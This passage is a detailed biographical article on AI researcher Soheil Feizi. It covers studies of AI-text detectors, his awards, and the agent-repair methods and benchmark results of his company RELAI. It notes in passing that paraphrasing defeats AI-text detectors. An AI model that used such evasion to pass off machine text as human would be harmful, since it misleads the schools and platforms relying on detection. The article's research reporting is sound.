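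Maryland researchers including Feizi tested a dozen AI detection services and found that they wrongly flagged human writing about 6.8% of the time on average, according to a New York Times passage quoted in the blog post *Current AI Detectors are Not Ready*. At that rate, a university that checked 1,000 honest essays would accuse about 68 students. Error rates differ between services, and the better ones may be accurate enough to prompt a conversation with a student, but hardly enough to prove misconduct.

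The lab has studied images as well as text. In *Reliable & Trustworthy AI*, Feizi lists the limits and "real-world fragility" of AI-image detection and watermarking among the lab's research topics.

### Advice to schools and platforms

In many interviews about detectors, Feizi consistently opposed relying on them to punish students. Feizi told a columnist that detectors "have a very high false-positive rate" and are not hard to get around. The department at the University of Maryland reposted the article as *Detecting AI may be impossible. That's a big problem for teachers* (2023). After the test of a dozen services, Feizi told the New York Times that current detectors "are not ready to be used in practice in schools".

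Feizi said in the University of Maryland's *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?* (2023) that "banning LLMs and apps like ChatGPT is not the answer," and argued for building them into education where they could do good. Feizi suggested that platforms use checks that do not depend on a post's wording, such as verifying the phone number behind an account or watching for unusual submission patterns. Feizi also held that a detector need not be perfect if it makes abuse harder, and that developers could start by closing the loopholes researchers had already found.

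Some of these statements went further than the research. In the same interview, Feizi said that paraphrasing took even the best detector from 100% accuracy to a coin flip, whereas the published paper reports that paraphrasing weakened some detectors more than others. Feizi also said that nobody could ever reliably tell whether a random sentence came from a person or an AI. For one short sentence, that is close to what the theorem implies if the total variation distance between human and AI text is as small as Feizi assumed, but the claim doesn't extend to a long document or an account with hundreds of posts.

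Furong Huang, the reply's senior author, was interviewed alongside Feizi and expected "a constant arms race" between generators and detectors. Huang agreed that existing detectors were imperfect but thought giving up on them would leave the public exposed, particularly minorities who already face bias. Huang also wanted policymakers to set rules for language models while researchers worked on better detectors and watermarks.

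### TRAILS and the House task force

Feizi is a co-investigator at the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), one of the AI institutes supported by the National Science Foundation. According to the University of Maryland, he and other TRAILS faculty have a project examining unsettled legal, aesthetic and computational questions about image generators such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney, which turn written descriptions into pictures.

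Feizi's TRAILS profile also includes work on what image models learn, some of it older than this project. In *Salient ImageNet*, Sahil Singla and Feizi looked for "spurious" features, which often appear next to an object but aren't part of it. For example, a model may recognise a plaster by the fingers around it and miss one still in its box. Singla and Feizi had people look at the five images that most strongly activated a given neuron and judge whether it was responding to the object or to its surroundings. They then extended those judgements to many more images without further human work. Several popular models relied heavily on spurious features, so a high score on the standard test did not show that they had learned to recognise the objects.

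FALCON, a 2023 method by Neha Kalibhat, Feizi and colleagues, describes a model's internal features in words. It collects captions for the image regions that activate a feature, then removes words that also fit images that activate it only weakly. In the models they studied, single features could explain less than 20% of what the model represented, and groups of features were easier to interpret.

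Feizi's policy work reached Congress in 2024, though the details are unclear. The House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence had 12 Democrats and 12 Republicans and spent nearly a year consulting more than 100 experts, according to Colorado Politics' *US House task force releases report on AI regulation* (2024). Its report, published that December, has 15 chapters with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to the Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024).

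On a personal web page, Feizi describes having "testified" before the task force on AI safety and reliability. The University of Maryland says only that Feizi "contributed" to the report. Both may be accurate, but no transcript, written statement or date has been found to confirm formal testimony. Feizi was probably one of the roughly 100 experts the members consulted. No known record links any specific recommendation to Feizi's advice.

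### The Army award and the PECASE

The Army Research Office gave Feizi its Early Career Program Award in 2023 for a project called "Provably Robust Dynamic Systems". The award was worth $360,000 over three years, the most allowed under the Army Research Laboratory's *Broad Agency Announcement for Foundational Research*, which caps these awards at $120,000 a year for three years. The University of Maryland's story about his 2025 presidential award mistakenly dates the Army award to "last year", which would mean 2024. The university's own announcement, *Feizi Receives Prestigious ARO Early Career Program Award*, is dated 19 July 2023, and the college ran the news that August.

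The project extends the lab's earlier work on guarantees to systems that make a series of decisions, such as robots or supply chain planning systems. A certificate for an image classifier covers one altered image, but an attacker can watch how such a system defends itself at one step and change tactics at the next. Feizi argued that methods designed for single images fall short against this kind of attacker, and proposed to develop practical defences with mathematical guarantees for these systems.

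On 14 January 2025 President Biden named Feizi a winner of the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE), which the US government calls its highest honour for early-career researchers. The 399 winners included six connected with Maryland, according to the University of Maryland's *Agonafer, Anderson, Cleveland and Zwolak Receive Presidential Early Career Award* (2025). The number was large partly because the announcement covered winners from 2018 to 2022, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *The White House Honors Nearly 400 Federally Funded Early-Career Scientists*.

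Federal agencies recommend PECASE candidates, and the White House makes the final choice. NASA's *PECASE Information/Requirements* gives two criteria: innovative research relevant to the agency's mission, and service to the community through leadership, teaching or outreach. Winners must be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, and can win only once. Candidates must generally be within five years of starting a tenure-track post or winning their first competitive federal research grant.

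In the Army, for example, researchers cannot apply for a nomination. Once a year, program managers choose candidates from among the researchers who have sent them proposals, based on outside reviews and each person's potential to contribute to science and the Army's mission. They then invite each candidate to submit a larger proposal, with letters of recommendation and a summary of outreach work. An Army winner can receive up to $200,000 a year for five years. Other agencies set their own amounts, and NSF describes the award in general as a citation, a plaque and up to five years of research funding.

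The Department of Defense nominated Feizi. The White House's *President Biden Honors Nearly 400 Federally Funded Early-Career Scientists* (2025) lists Feizi among 40 people under the department's name and lists the Army Research Office, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research separately. Which part of the department made the nomination is unconfirmed. If the winners do date from 2018 to 2022, Feizi was selected before the 2023 Army award, probably for earlier work such as the research on guarantees rather than for the text-detection paper that had made Feizi better known.

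## The company RELAI and Feizi's present roles, 2024 to 2026

Feizi founded RELAI in 2024. By October of that year he was its chief executive and on leave from the University of Maryland. The company began by checking chatbots' answers and has since moved to repairing AI agents, which are language models that can carry out tasks by running commands, searching databases or using other software.

### From chatbots to agents

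RELAI launched its first product, a set of tools for checking AI models' answers during a chat, on 29 October 2024. The tools worked with models such as GPT-4, Claude, Llama and Gemini and flagged likely hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. RELAI described the tools as available to individuals and businesses in *World renowned AI expert, Soheil Feizi announces the launch* (2024), but both had to join a waitlist. The announcement included no accuracy figures. Feizi and colleagues published *LLM-Check*, a paper on detecting hallucinations, the same year, but it is unconfirmed whether the product used its method.

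RELAI's company page lists Priyatham Kattakinda as technical lead and Wenxiao Wang as head of AI. Both have Maryland doctorates, and Wang co-wrote the 2023 paper on detecting AI text.

By December 2025 RELAI was selling a simulator for testing agents and an optimiser called Maestro, according to its *Optimized Agentic AI on Your Data*. In *Maestro*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2025) describe an agent as a graph. Each node is a component, such as a call to a language model or a search tool, and the links determine what information goes where. Maestro first keeps the graph fixed and tries different prompts, models and settings. It then tries small changes to the graph, such as an extra node or tool, and keeps a change if the agent's estimated score rises enough. Written comments on failed runs guide what it tries next. The company advertised its platform as open source, but Maestro's technical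 details are proprietary, according to the paper.

Maestro's main competitor in the paper was GEPA, which improves an agent's prompts but does not change its graph. On 300 test questions from HotpotQA, where each answer requires combining several documents, Maestro reached 70.33% by changing only prompts, against 69.00% for GEPA, a difference of four questions. Maestro needed 240 rollouts (trial runs of the agent), while GEPA was allowed 6,438. When Maestro also changed the graph, it reached 72.33% after 2,220 rollouts.

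The saving in rollouts looks much smaller on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. Maestro's prompts scored 56.12% after 700 rollouts, and the best version of GEPA peaked at 55.95% after 678. Changing the graph helped more, raising the score to 59.18% after 900 rollouts. Wang and colleagues took the competing methods' scores from the GEPA paper instead of rerunning the methods.

A more practical test used an agent that interviews customers about their finances and must cover five branches of questions. The original agent completed 1 of 50 simulated interviews. Improving the prompts and choosing among models raised the completion rate to 66%, and adding a running list of finished branches raised it to 92%. A 2% starting point is easy to beat, but the example shows a fault that rewriting the prompt only partly fixed.

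Maestro evaluates a change by its effect on the overall score, so a change that fixed five cases and broke two that had worked before could count as progress. Software developers call such breakage a regression, and preventing regressions is the central idea of the platform RELAI launched in June 2026.

### How the 2026 platform works

RELAI calls its method verifiable continual learning. In his conference talk *Continual Learning for AI Agents*, Feizi (2026) gave the example of a support agent that cites an out-of-date policy and skips a required escalation. The developers have a log of the conversation and perhaps an expert's comment on it, but they can't rerun the log to see whether a modified agent would do better.

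The platform therefore turns the log into a replayable test. It creates a simulated customer with similar aims, provides real or mock versions of the agent's tools, and sets rules for scoring the outcome. This is probably the hardest step to get right, because a fix that works with an unrealistic simulated customer may fail with a real one.

The next step is to find the cause. The agent's memory may hold the old policy, or its prompt may be unclear. A tool may return the policy in a confusing form, the workflow may allow a refund without an escalation, or the model may reason badly. Each cause needs a different fix, and the platform looks for the smallest lasting fix instead of adding another instruction to the prompt every time.

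It then tries out candidate repairs, checking them against earlier tests as well as the new one. The written version of Feizi's talk expresses the rule as a formula:

maximise S(A′, Eₖ₊₁), subject to S(A′, Eᵢ) ≥ S(A, Eᵢ) for i = 1, …, K

Here A is the existing agent, A′ is the candidate, E₁ to Eₖ are the earlier tests, Eₖ₊₁ is the new one, and S is the score. The platform looks for the agent that scores highest on the new failure without scoring lower on any earlier test. It discards candidates that break this rule during the search, whereas many other systems check for regressions only after choosing a change. Developers receive the result as a pull request, a proposed code change that they can review before accepting.

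Applying the rule literally would be difficult, because agents often behave differently from one run to the next. Suppose an agent has passed 50 earlier tests and would pass each of them 95% of the time on a rerun. Even with no change to the agent, it has a 92% chance of failing at least one. Applied strictly, the rule would reject almost every good repair, so a practical version needs repeated runs or some tolerance. Testing also becomes more expensive as the collection of old tests grows. Feizi said the cost should grow more slowly than the number of tests, but did not explain how.

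Feizi also described each fix as "proven to break nothing that already worked". This is a much weaker kind of proof than the lab's earlier mathematical guarantees, because passing the old tests gives evidence about the tested situations and similar ones, but no guarantee about untested ones.

In a demonstration with a fictional support agent and a rude caller, one round of optimisation raised the score to 97%. Feizi gave the starting score as 78% at one point and 87% at another, but only 87% fits the reported ten-point gain.

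### Funding and customers

RELAI opened the platform to a limited group on 10 June 2026 and planned a wider release for 22 June. The conference organiser AI Engineer later described the platform as in public preview.

On launch day, RELAI (2026) announced total funding of $6.9 million. The venture capital firm .406 Ventures led a new round of $5.4 million, in which the AI Tinkerers Fund and others also invested. The remaining $1.5 million came from an earlier round led by Non sibi Ventures and Tedco, a state-backed investor in Maryland, according to SiliconANGLE's *Relai raises $6.9M to enable verifiable and continuous learning for AI agents* (2026). The company also has a small-business research award from the National Science Foundation.

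RELAI reported that its platform raised a financial services agent's validation score from 39% to 80% and, in a proof of concept, a healthcare agent's from 62% to 96%. The company did not name either customer or disclose how many cases it tested, how it scored them, or whether the optimiser had already worked on the same cases. Developers often use validation cases to choose between versions of a system, which tends to inflate the chosen version's score. RELAI also did not compare the results with what an engineer could have achieved in the same time. The figures are a reason to try the product but weak evidence of how well it works in general.

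One customer has commented publicly: Nikhil Krishnan, chief technology officer of the business software company C3 AI, said RELAI had helped the company turn difficult cases into tests and then into "measurable improvements" in agents it ships, though he gave no numbers.

### The Terminal-Bench study

The best public evidence for the company's method, RELAI-VCL, is a study by three RELAI staff. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) asked whether an optimiser can improve an agent twice without undoing its earlier gains. They compared RELAI-VCL with GEPA and with Meta Harness, which rewrites the code around the language model. All three methods started from the same agent, which used GPT-5.5.

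The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Each optimiser had 200 rollouts to improve the agent on 12 hard tasks. The researchers then tested the agent on those tasks plus 10 new ones, gave the optimiser another 200 rollouts on all 22, and tested again. Every agent attempted each task twice. The counts of successful attempts below are calculated from the published percentages.

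| Agent | First 12 tasks, after round one | All 22 tasks, after round one | All 22 tasks, after round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 62.5% (15 of 24) | 56.8% (25 of 44) | not re-optimised |
| GEPA | 70.8% (17 of 24) | 54.5% (24 of 44) | 72.7% (32 of 44) |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% (16 of 24) | 68.2% (30 of 44) | 59.1% (26 of 44) |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% (19 of 24) | 72.7% (32 of 44) | 77.3% (34 of 44) |

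RELAI-VCL had the highest score at each of the three stages and averaged 76.4%, compared with 66.0% for GEPA and 64.6% for Meta Harness. But the numbers are very small. RELAI-VCL's final lead over GEPA was two attempts out of 44, which could easily be chance, and GEPA fell below the original agent after round one by a single attempt.

The middle column also mixes old tasks with new ones. Wang and colleagues report that RELAI-VCL solved 65% of attempts on the new tasks alone, or 13 of 20, which matches its 32 successes minus the 19 earlier ones. The same subtraction gives Meta Harness 14 of 20 and GEPA 7 of 20, compared with 10 for the original agent. So Meta Harness probably did slightly better than RELAI's method on tasks the optimisers had not seen.

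The researchers also read GEPA's prompt, and what they found makes the case against GEPA stronger than its overall score suggests. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first round and to 195 after the second. Most of the first round's growth came from lessons about particular tasks. RELAI-VCL made more general changes, such as adding a check that the agent must pass before declaring a task complete.

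Wang and colleagues conclude that gains compounded only when regression control was part of the search, but their experiment can't establish that this was the cause. RELAI-VCL could change prompts, tools, memory, workflow and code, whereas the version of GEPA they carried through both rounds could change only prompts. They also did not test RELAI-VCL without its regression check, or with a check only at the end. Meta Harness's poor final score does show the value of checking, since every candidate from its second round did worse than the agent it already had. But a comparison at the end would have been enough to keep the old agent, which scored 68.2%.

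The researchers acknowledge that they ran only two rounds and that the benchmark's tasks have little in common, unlike the failures of a single business agent. They also had reliable automatic scoring, which companies rarely have for real conversations. They released the agents from each stage, so others can rerun the tests.

### Agents and elapsed time

In October 2025 the Reliable AI Lab posted its own study of agents, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025), originally titled *Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*. The study examined whether agents notice that information has gone out of date. An agent that looked up a share price an hour ago should check it again before answering a new question about it, but it has no reason to look up the radius of the Earth twice.

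The researchers built 1,864 conversations covering 76 scenarios, and gave each conversation three versions with different gaps before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should answer directly or use a tool to check again. The researchers discarded cases where the judges were unsure, leaving 3,016. They scored 18 models by averaging two rates: how often a model used a tool when people wanted it to, and how often it refrained when they did not. A model that always checks gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

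The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and no model exceeded 65% with a timestamp on every message. Timestamps made most models use tools more often in general, including when people thought it unnecessary. The Qwen3 models' step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers could read, mentioned a timestamp less than 4% of the time.

A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but did little for most other models. Further training on the human judgements greatly improved small open models, even on scenarios held back from training. Those scenarios came from the same data set, so some of the gain may come from learning its conventions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

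The acknowledgements in Cheng and colleagues' paper include an "ONR PECASE Award", which suggests that Feizi's presidential award came through the Office of Naval Research, part of the Defense Department.

### Present roles

Feizi was still RELAI's chief executive in January 2025, but by June 2026 Feizi's title was founder and chief science officer. RELAI did not name a chief executive when it announced its funding that month, and it is unconfirmed who took over the job, or when. The company's undated web page, written after the presidential award, still lists Feizi as chief executive and on leave from Maryland.

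Feizi's leave has probably ended. On his university home page, which includes news from 2026, he appears as an associate professor, invites applications from students and postdoctoral researchers, and does not mention leave. But professors keep their titles while on leave, and no announcement of a return is known. The page also lists a Google research award from January 2026, without giving the amount. The award consists of a gift and cloud credits for using Google's Gemini models in research on reliable foundation models, the large general-purpose models that chatbots and agents run on.
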